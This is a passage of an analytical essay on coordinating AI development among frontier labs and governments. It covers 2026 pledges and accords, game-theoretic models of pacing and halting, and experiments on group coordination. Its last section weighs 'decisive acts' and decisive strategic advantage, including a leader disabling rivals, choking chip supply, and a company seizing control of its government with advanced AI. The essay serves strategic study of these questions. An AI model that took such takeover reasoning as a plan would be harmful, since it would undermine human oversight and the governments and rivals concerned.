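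Katja Grace (2026), in the AI Impacts blog post *An easy coordination problem?*, points out that four of the people supposedly trapped in the race say that AI poses a huge risk: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Grace doubts that a mutual pause would fail if they talked it over and decided they wanted one, since they are rich, powerful and good at getting difficult things done. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace sees no reason to assume that he is beyond reason or incentives, or that nobody can reach him.

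Counted this way, the problem has five players and ten pairs, few enough players to fit around one table. Grace was writing in April, and in September the four leaders took less than a day to agree in public that AI should slow down. By early December, though, they had not agreed on a speed limit. This doesn't refute Grace, whose argument is about what would happen if they decided to pause together. Amodei, for one, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The leaders may be stuck because they want different things, and having few players doesn't resolve that.

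The United States and China face the same difficulty, even though they are the only two countries near the frontier. By the repeated-game condition, an agreement between them should be easier to keep than one among companies. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Later that month the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but President Trump told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). For Trump, the size of the lead was a reason not to cooperate even with a single rival.

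### What developers have signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding promise that a large group of AI companies has made. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, no one could enforce the promise, and several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their plans. Anthropic signed, but its current policy includes no commitment to stop that applies regardless of what other developers do.

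*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement from July 2026, asks the US government to support work on the tools for pacing, which it says don't yet exist. The employees who signed it did so as individuals, and none of them promises to slow down. Their number has grown from 1,171 to 1,386, and they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge is especially useful in an assurance game. In the earlier example with two developers, a developer had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would slow down. If a developer needs all of its rivals to slow down, and they decide independently, it must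 be 82 percent sure of each one when there are three developers, 90 percent sure when there are five, and 98 percent sure when there are twenty.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slower pace. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Only the first step can work with a single developer, and Anthropic committed to it on its own. Huamani and Chan report that Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

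Amodei also ranks agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That would reduce both what a country loses by complying and what it gains by cheating, as long as it couldn't turn a small gain in speed into a permanent lead.

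The chief executives' public agreement had no enforcement mechanism. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies seem to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI had postponed its offering, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

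Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
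- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these commitments limits how fast they improve their AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and some companies were already taking some of the steps it calls for. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

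The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers as six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down models under their control. Companies and governments also promise to share information about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the signers set no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

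The table's last column counts how many of the six developers in contention in early December 2026 took part. With a six-month window, those six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon and probably Meta.

| Statement or agreement | Signers or supporters | Notable absentees | Content | Developers in contention that took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No development or deployment above risk thresholds that each company sets for itself | 5 of 6 |
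| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 employees | Companies and governments as such | Request for US support in building tools for pacing | None as a company |
| Calls for a slower pace, September 2026 | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | Chinese developers, governments | General support for slowing down, with no agreed limit | 3 of 6 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers | Controls, audits and board oversight, with no limit on speed | 4 of 6 |
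| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 states at first | United States, China, Google, Meta | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports, with no shared risk limits | 2 of 6 |

Moonshot is missing from every row that lists companies. If a pacing agreement had begun in early December with the same members as the Seoul commitments, the September calls or the White House Accord, it would have lasted about three months before Moonshot reached the leader's present level. An agreement among the Paris Call's members would have lasted less time, because Google, which was closer to the leader than Moonshot, did not sign the Call.

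### Are wider agreements weaker?

If every signer can refuse a clause it dislikes, a larger group will probably agree on fewer clauses, because it is more likely to include someone who objects to any given one.

The promises about outside evaluation fit this pattern, becoming easier to keep as the group grew from one company to ten. Anthropic, acting on its own, promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI said it would follow. The six companies in the White House Accord agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. The ten companies in the Paris Call agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with their existing practices.

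The Seoul commitments don't fit the pattern, because they had the most companies, including a Chinese one, and were the only agreement in the table that committed companies not to develop a model under some conditions. Companies may have found that easy to sign in 2024, when dangerous capabilities seemed further away and each company could choose its own thresholds.

Even without this exception, a handful of cases could prove very little, because the agreements differ in much more than their number of signers. Trump, who hosted the White House Accord, promised on the same day not to limit AI development, so the accord might have left out speed even if fewer than six companies had taken part. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a weak text attracts more signers. And because no group has signed a limit on speed, the record can't show whether three developers would keep to one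 better than five would.

A fairer test would offer the same text to groups of different sizes. The Paris Call came slightly closer to this than the others because its list of signers stayed open. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day after the signing, lists three more states (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and one fewer company (Sakana AI is missing). It also adds "verification" to the areas in which the signers want immediate results. One added word is too little to show a trend, but in this case the text didn't get weaker as more states joined.

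## Halting development when every developer must stop

A pacing agreement can still do some good if one developer ignores it, because all the others are moving more slowly. A halt is more fragile. It is a weakest-link problem, because it is meant to prevent anyone from building AI beyond some level, and one developer that carries on can build it.

Suppose each developer has a 95 percent chance of complying, whatever the others do. The chance that all n developers comply is 0.95 to the power n, which is 86 percent with three developers, 77 percent with five and 36 percent with twenty. For a 90 percent chance that everyone complies, each developer would need a 96.5 percent chance of complying if there were three developers, and a 99.5 percent chance if there were twenty.

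A longer halt is more likely to fail. If the 95 percent applies to each six-month period, a two-year halt has a 54 percent chance of lasting with three developers, 36 percent with five and less than 2 percent with twenty.

The number of developers affects the chance that one will refuse to stop, and the refuser's distance from the leader affects how long the others have to persuade it or resume development. Their restraint still does some good in the meantime. In Gan's model, when one of three developers almost stops, it achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

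### When compliance is not independent

In practice, developers' decisions about whether to stop are linked. Developers may act alike because they see the same alarming test result, answer to the same government or trust the same inspector. They may also act differently, because the reward for continuing may grow as more rivals stop.

If the developers always act together, the chance that all comply is 95 percent for any n. At the other extreme, no two developers ever refuse at the same time, so their 5 percent chances of refusing add up. The table also includes an intermediate case where the developers act together half of the time and independently the other half.

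| Developers (n) | Refusals never coincide | Independent | Linked half of the time | Always act as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 65% | 95% |

With three or five developers, the chance that all of them stop is close to its lowest when they decide independently, so links between their decisions can lower it only slightly and may raise it a good deal. If three American and two Chinese companies each do as their government decides, and each government is 95 percent reliable, the chance of full compliance is 90 percent, compared with 77 percent if the five companies decided independently with the same reliability. With twenty developers, the chance depends mostly on how their decisions are linked.

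The table holds each developer's reliability at 95 percent, which may be too generous. A developer that stops only because it expects the others to stop will become less reliable when it starts to doubt them, even if nobody has refused yet.

### Experiments in which the lowest choice counts

Economists have studied this kind of doubt with a game in which nobody gains by cheating. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play it without talking. In each round, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and then learned only the group's lowest choice. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest choice, minus 10 cents times their own choice.

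Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. A player who chose 6 while everyone else chose 7 earned $1.20 instead of $1.30, so the only reason to undercut the group was the fear that someone else would choose a low number.

That fear was enough to keep the lowest choice at 1 in every round after the third in all seven large groups. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72 percent of the players had come down to 1 within ten rounds.

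Some groups then played a version in which high numbers cost nothing. In the first round 84 percent of players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did, so they evidently understood the game. When the cost returned, high numbers were risky again, and within five rounds 84 percent of players were choosing 1 even though they had just cooperated.

Pairs did far better. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. But when players changed partners every round, their choices drifted with no clear trend, so some of the pairs' success came from dealing with the same person each time.

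The payoffs help explain why group size matters so much. A player deciding between 1 and 7 should choose 7 if there is at least a 50 percent chance that everyone else will. In a pair, that means being 50 percent sure of one other person, while in a group of fifteen it means being 95 percent sure of each of the other fourteen, if they choose independently.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results for intermediate group sizes from several studies of the same kind of game. The table shows how the groups performed in the fifth round.

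| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline happens between two and six players. This is a problem for AI because, in early December 2026, three developers were in contention with a three-month window and at least six with a six-month window.

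Large groups find it hard to coordinate even when players can talk, according to Weber. The experiments also make a halt look easier than it would be in one respect, because a player who undercut the group only lost money, but an AI developer that carries on while the others stop may win the race.

### Starting with two

Weber also tested a remedy. Twelve students sat in a room, but only two played at first. The others joined over time, almost always one by one, on a schedule everybody knew. In nine sessions the newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round, but in three others they couldn't.

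Five comparison groups started with all twelve players, and the lowest choice in each fell to 1. The nine groups whose newcomers knew the history did better on average. When they reached twelve players, the lowest choice was 7 in three groups, between 3 and 5 in another three, and 1 in the rest. In the three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight players.

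This is promising but not conclusive, because the advantage over the comparison groups is only weakly significant (p < 0.1) if we count each session as one observation, as we probably should. In a related experiment that Weber describes, four people acting as managers chose how fast to enlarge their groups, and all four went too fast at first. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

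*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* describes an experiment in which players could leave groups and groups could merge. Most communities ended up with large groups that cooperated well. These groups grew from small "seed" groups whose members made the maximum effort and didn't panic when results dipped for a round.

A halt could grow in the same way. The two leading developers would stop first, and others would join one at a time after seeing that the earlier members had kept their word. But Weber's players only collected a fixed payment while they waited to join, whereas developers outside a halt would keep improving their AI. His groups took 17 or 18 rounds to reach twelve players. If each round were a month, a developer three months behind the leaders would overtake them long before the group was complete.

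Slow growth is easier to combine with pacing. If the members cut their speed by a fifth and an outsider three months behind doesn't, the outsider needs 15 months to catch up. That might be long enough to add several developers one by one.

### Stopping only if the rival stops

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. (By November, Amodei opposed a general pause.) Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why firms that all want to stop together might not stop.

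Their model has two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning from what it has built.

While the danger is small, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the danger grows large enough, the firm wants to stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, the danger would continue and the rival's progress would reduce its profits.

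Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and that the yearly rate of disaster starts at 10 percent and doubles every year. If the rival makes no progress, continuing is worthwhile only while the firm's profit growth rate exceeds the disaster rate. The two rates are equal after about 2.3 years.

Both firms then stop at that point, provided each immediately sees what the other does. Once firm A has stopped, only firm B's work is creating danger, and that work is no longer worth the risk, so B stops immediately too. Firm A can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger without leaving it behind, and it has no reason to continue.

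Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument works for any number of developers. With three, the last will stop if the other two have, so the second can safely stop after the first. The first can therefore safely stop too. Twenty developers can halt as easily as two if everyone sees each stop immediately and everyone knows that everyone is rational.

Those conditions are demanding, and they become more so as n grows. The first of three developers to stop relies on two others to follow, while the first of twenty relies on nineteen, and on each of them trusting those that haven't stopped yet.

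### Slow news

Developers may not notice for some time that a rival has stopped, since much of their work is secret. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. A firm that stops first is worse off during that delay, because its rival keeps gaining on it and prolongs the danger.

If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years, if one unit of time is a year. The example is extreme, with a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year of racing and a discount rate of 10 percent a year. But it suggests that if the firms trust each other to respond, they don't need very fast inspections.

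The problem is milder when delays are shorter. Each firm would prefer to stop after seeing the other stop, so both go somewhat past the point where they should have stopped. The upper bound on this overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

The two-firm result covers only one rival, but we can extend it by supposing that every rival stops as soon as it notices the first stop. If the delays in noticing are independent and average three months each, the last of two rivals notices after 4.5 months on average, the last of four after 6.3 months and the last of nineteen after 10.6 months. If an inspector told every rival at once, the delay would no longer grow with the number of rivals.

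### Rivals who may never stop

Allowing for a rival that might never stop is the most damaging change to the model. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a developer that sees no danger, or cares only about winning, would behave the same way. Each firm then has to estimate the probability that the other is willing to stop.

When this trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, either both willing firms stop at the same moment or neither ever stops. When trust is high, a firm is prepared to stop first and wait for the other to follow, so a race to certain disaster is no longer an equilibrium.

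Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. In the numerical example, suppose that each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop:

- If news takes three years on average, the firms may stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous.
- If news takes one year, waiting for proof becomes attractive. Both firms wait, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
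- If news takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough, so stopping first is worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh solve the model only for two firms, so applying it to more firms requires extending it. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of being the kind that never stops, the probability that a developer in a field of n developers faces at least one such rival is 1 − 0.95^(n − 1).

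A developer will stop first only if it thinks its rivals are likely enough to follow. In the example, with an average delay of three months, a developer with a single rival must think there is at least a 6 percent chance that the rival will follow. If we treat several rivals as one that follows only if all of them do, the developer must trust each one enough for the chance that they all follow to reach 6 percent.

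| Developers (n) | Chance that at least one rival never stops | Trust needed in each rival to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 19% | 50% |
| 20 | 62% | 86% |

The trust figures are low because the example is so dangerous. Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing, so even a small chance that the others will stop makes stopping worth the risk. With less danger, developers would need to trust one another more. The table also leaves out the extra time it takes for many rivals to notice a stop.

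At 95 percent trust in each rival, a developer would be willing to stop first in all four cases, even with nineteen rivals. The halt could still fail because one of the developers may be the kind that never stops. The chance that at least one of all n developers is of this kind is 14 percent with three developers, 23 percent with five and 64 percent with twenty (100 percent minus the compliance figures). In the model, such a developer continues until disaster strikes, however willing the others are to stop.

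In the model, both firms start level. If the developer that never stops is several months behind, and new danger comes only from going beyond the existing frontier, the others have those months to respond. A larger lead gives them more time but doesn't make it less likely that there is a developer that never stops.

### Pauses that developers can end

Fudenberg and Koh drop the strong assumption that stopping is permanent. Their September model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, has two firms that can change speed at any time. Even if both firms pause, the danger doesn't end at once, because AI remains dangerous while it is ahead of safety research.

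When the firms are level, they cooperate by pausing until safety research catches up and then advancing at its speed. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 8 percent a year and that safety research moves at half of full speed. Advancing at the speed of safety research would then raise profits by 4 percent a year, 4 percentage points less than racing. Both firms are therefore better off at the slower speed if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 4 percent a year.

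At intermediate levels of risk, firms may race anyway. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but it doesn't rule out a race, even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

In the pacing equilibrium, if one firm is ahead, the follower keeps racing. The leader goes a certain distance beyond safety research, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, but the leader's margin disappears as it waits. The model has only two firms, but if the same pattern held with many near-peers, a leader that paused long enough would be level with several of them, and they would all have to pace together from then on.

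### A pause that starts with a failed test

A halt also needs a starting signal. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose, the signal is a test result. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related activities too.
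4. They analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds.

The third step addresses a weakness of pausing alone. A developer that reports a failure loses less of its lead if its rivals also have to pause, so it has less reason to hide the result or avoid the test. If everyone pauses related work for the same length of time, its lead stays about the same.

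With more developers, there are more models that could fail a test and trigger a pause. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of failing in any quarter, there would be a pause in 14 percent of quarters with three developers, 23 percent with five and 64 percent with twenty. A scheme that interrupts everyone's work that often would probably lose support. If several developers reached the same dangerous capability at about the same time, one pause could cover all of them, so there would be fewer pauses.

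Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions, which differ in who has to agree:

- In a purely voluntary version, developers sign nothing, and public pressure is the only thing that makes them pause.
- In a collective agreement, the participating developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions.
- With a shared auditor, developers agree to pause if any model fails that auditor's tests.
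- In the legal version, a government requires the tests and the pauses. Developers don't have to agree, but a national law may not reach those in other countries.

They consider the idea promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look a lot like a cartel, even when the reason for it is good. This matters most for the versions that rely on agreement between companies, which also become harder to arrange as the number of developers grows.

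### Promises that depend on other developers

None of the joint statements of 2026 commits its signers to a halt, but some companies have made conditional promises of their own. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That version didn't make the pause depend on what competitors did. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, though not necessarily the same promise.

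Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

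There is some dispute about how firm such pledges were. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that an essay on commitments of this type wasn't explicit about pausing alone, but thought it would be odd to read it as making an exception for cases where rivals carried on. Anthropic now describes its earlier commitment as applying whether or not other developers did the same.

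By contrast, OpenAI may loosen its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to its April 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

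Most of OpenAI's rules concern the release of models, but its *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The rewrite may have changed the clause about rivals.

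The table shows how many other developers each promise depends on.

| Promise | Condition | How many others must show restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Protections aren't ready for the next level of capability | None |
| Anthropic, 2026, with a significant lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | None |
| Anthropic, 2026, with close competitors | Strong evidence that competitors with such models are taking adequate precautions | All competitors that have such a model or soon will |
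| OpenAI, April 2025 | No other frontier developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | All, since one exception allows OpenAI to adjust |

Two of the four promises depend on every relevant rival. If each rival has an independent 95 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them are is 90 percent with three developers in total, 81 percent with five and 38 percent with twenty. Anthropic's chance of having its condition met would be lower, because it also needs strong evidence about each rival.

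If one careless rival causes the condition to fail, OpenAI may relax its rules only within limits. Anthropic is no longer committed to matching its rivals, but it keeps the plans it made regardless of what they do.

If several companies adopt conditions like these, their policies create an assurance game. As long as all of them are careful, every condition is met and they all have to stay careful, but if one relaxes, it may release another from its promise, and so on.

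### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

If the race was already an assurance game, good evidence that the others will stop is enough to get each developer to halt, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to threaten a penalty for carrying on.

Whether a developer would stop if all the others did depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose it values winning the race at 1, losing to a safe rival at −1, a catastrophe at −9 and a halt that everyone respects at 0. If the others have stopped and it puts the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe at p, carrying on is worth (1 − p) − 9p. That is better than halting only if p is below 10 percent, so the developer is in a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 percent and an assurance game when p is higher.

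The number of developers doesn't appear in this calculation. A developer deciding whether to continue alone faces the same choice whether 2 or 19 others have stopped.

The number of developers matters when a developer isn't sure that the others will stop. If one rival continues, the developer gains 1 − p by joining the race, because it then has an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. If we assume that rivals decide independently and that at most one continues, we can compare this gain with the loss from racing alone to find how sure the developer must be that each rival will stop.

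| Chance of catastrophe (p) | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 44% | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 58% | 89% |

Greater danger makes a halt much easier to reach among two or three developers. But with twenty, each developer must be 89 percent sure that each rival will stop, even if AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

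There is good evidence that some developers are in an assurance game. Hassabis and Amodei said in January that they would favour a pause if everyone joined it. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same without meaning it, but the statement fits their long record of warning about catastrophe. Someone who puts a high probability on human extinction also seems to have little reason to continue after everyone else had stopped.

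One objection is that a halt may itself make it less dangerous for one developer to continue. Much of the risk in a race comes from haste, and a developer whose rivals have all stopped has no need to hurry. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent in a race but only 8 percent for a developer working alone and carefully, carrying on alone is worth 0.92 − 0.72, or 0.2, which is better than nothing. A developer would then be most tempted to break the halt when all its rivals were observing it. Whether careful solo work would be that much safer is an open question, and developers who think the technical problem is very hard will say it would not be.

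A second objection is that developers disagree about how great the danger is. A developer that puts it at 5 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma even if all its rivals are in an assurance game, and it can undo the halt for all of them. If each developer independently has an 80 percent chance of believing that the danger is above its own threshold, the chance that they all believe this is 51 percent with three developers, 33 percent with five and 1 percent with twenty.

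So the assurance-game view is probably right about some of the leading developers, and a halt among two or three of them might need little more than reliable inspections. In a field of twenty, at least one developer will almost certainly need a stronger reason to stop than knowing that all the others have stopped.

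## Decisive acts when several developers are close behind

A decisive act doesn't need other developers' agreement, whereas a halt works only if every developer stops. With twenty developers, at least one will almost certainly refuse to stop, so a decisive act may look like the only option left. But having more developers also makes a decisive act harder to carry out and gives more of them the chance to attempt one.

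### How many rivals the act must reach

The size of the lead limits how much time the leader has before the runner-up may be able to resist a decisive act or attempt its own, and the number of rivals determines how much the leader has to do in that time.

If a decisive act must succeed against each rival separately, with an independent 90 percent chance each time, its chance of succeeding against all of them is 81 percent with two rivals but only 14 percent with nineteen. An act that works through one bottleneck that every rival depends on has to succeed only once.

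| Rivals | Chance of success, separate acts | Chance per rival needed for 90% overall | Chance of success, one shared bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 94.9% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 97.4% | 90% |
| 19 | 14% | 99.4% | 90% |

Separate acts may also take longer. If the leader deals with one rival at a time and needs two weeks for each, two rivals take four weeks, four take eight and nineteen take 38. If every rival is again between three and six months behind, the leader could finish in time against two or four, but many of the nineteen would reach the leader's present level first.

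An act that stops most rivals gains the leader time if the rest are far behind. But an act that leaves even one capable rival isn't decisive, and it gives that rival a strong reason to speed up.

AI developers share some bottlenecks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that a powerful state could cut off the most advanced AI chips for months or even years, because their supply is so easy to disrupt. But rivals would keep the chips they already have, so a cutoff would probably slow them down without stopping them. It would also hurt everyone else who needs chips, perhaps including the leader.

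The number of rivals can matter even with a bottleneck, because a larger field is more likely to include a developer with another source of supply. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of having one, the chance that at least one rival does is 10 percent with two rivals, 19 percent with four and 62 percent with nineteen.

### How large a lead is enough

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage in relation to the whole world, so the number of rivals isn't part of the definition. That number can still matter indirectly, depending on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else starts, however many rivals there are. If it lasts two years, every developer within six months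 of the leader goes through most of it at the same time.

People often associate a decisive advantage with a "hard" takeoff, in which AI outgrows human control within a relatively short time (Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a slower takeoff could be enough. Kokotajlo assumes that the transition to advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. The equivalent lead would be three years if the AI transition were 10 times faster, and about four months if it were 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain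 a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo argues, against a common objection, that the leading project can pull ahead without innovating faster than all the others combined. In his simple model, each project can publish its innovations or keep them private, and every project can use whatever the others publish. The leader's gap over the runner-up therefore grows if it adds more private innovations than any other single project does, even if the others together innovate faster. In this argument the number of rivals hardly matters, because the leader only has to outpace each of them individually.

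Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that the original argument confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private ideas to stay a year ahead. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap stays at three seconds. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published ideas shrink a project's lead in time in the same way, because they help its competitors too.

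We can estimate this effect with Kokotajlo's assumption that a project progresses in proportion to the ideas it can use. Suppose progress speeds up a hundredfold and the leader discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself. A lead of one year then shrinks to about six days, in which the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 1.6 years. If it discovers 30 percent itself, the lead shrinks to two weeks, in which it makes four years of progress at the old pace.

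Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. The model doesn't easily support this, because such a company would have to start more than seven years ahead to end up with the equivalent of a 30-year lead, unless its share of the research grew along the way.

The correction also makes the number of rivals matter, but only if they publish. If equal developers do all the research and only the leader keeps its ideas private, the leader's share of the research is 33 percent with three developers, 20 percent with five and 5 percent with twenty. If every developer keeps its ideas private, each makes all its own progress, and the lead in time doesn't shrink however many developers there are.

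Even a large technological lead may not be enough for a company to win a war. The review quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it plausible that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for instance by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

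### When rivals combine against the leader

Rivals can also respond by joining forces. Kokotajlo doubts that this would work well, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it harder to pool than trade is. Kokotajlo adds that a successful coalition is just another project, and could itself gain a decisive advantage.

But rivals don't need to pool their research, or even talk, to work against the same target. A three-way duel, or truel, shows why. Each of the three players has a different chance of hitting their target, and everyone knows these chances. The next shooter is picked at random, and the last player left wins. Archetti's *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (2011) works through an example in which the players hit 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time.

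Each player would rather face the weaker of its two opponents in the final duel, so it shoots at the stronger one first. Both weaker players therefore aim at the strongest, and nobody aims at the weakest. The strongest player would be the favourite against either opponent alone, but with all three playing it wins 30 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the middle player and 37 percent for the weakest.

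This result depends on the size of the lead. If the two weaker players hit only 30 and 20 percent of the time, the formulas give the strongest a 49 percent chance of winning, more than either of the others. A leader is therefore most at risk from rivals turning against it when it is only slightly ahead.

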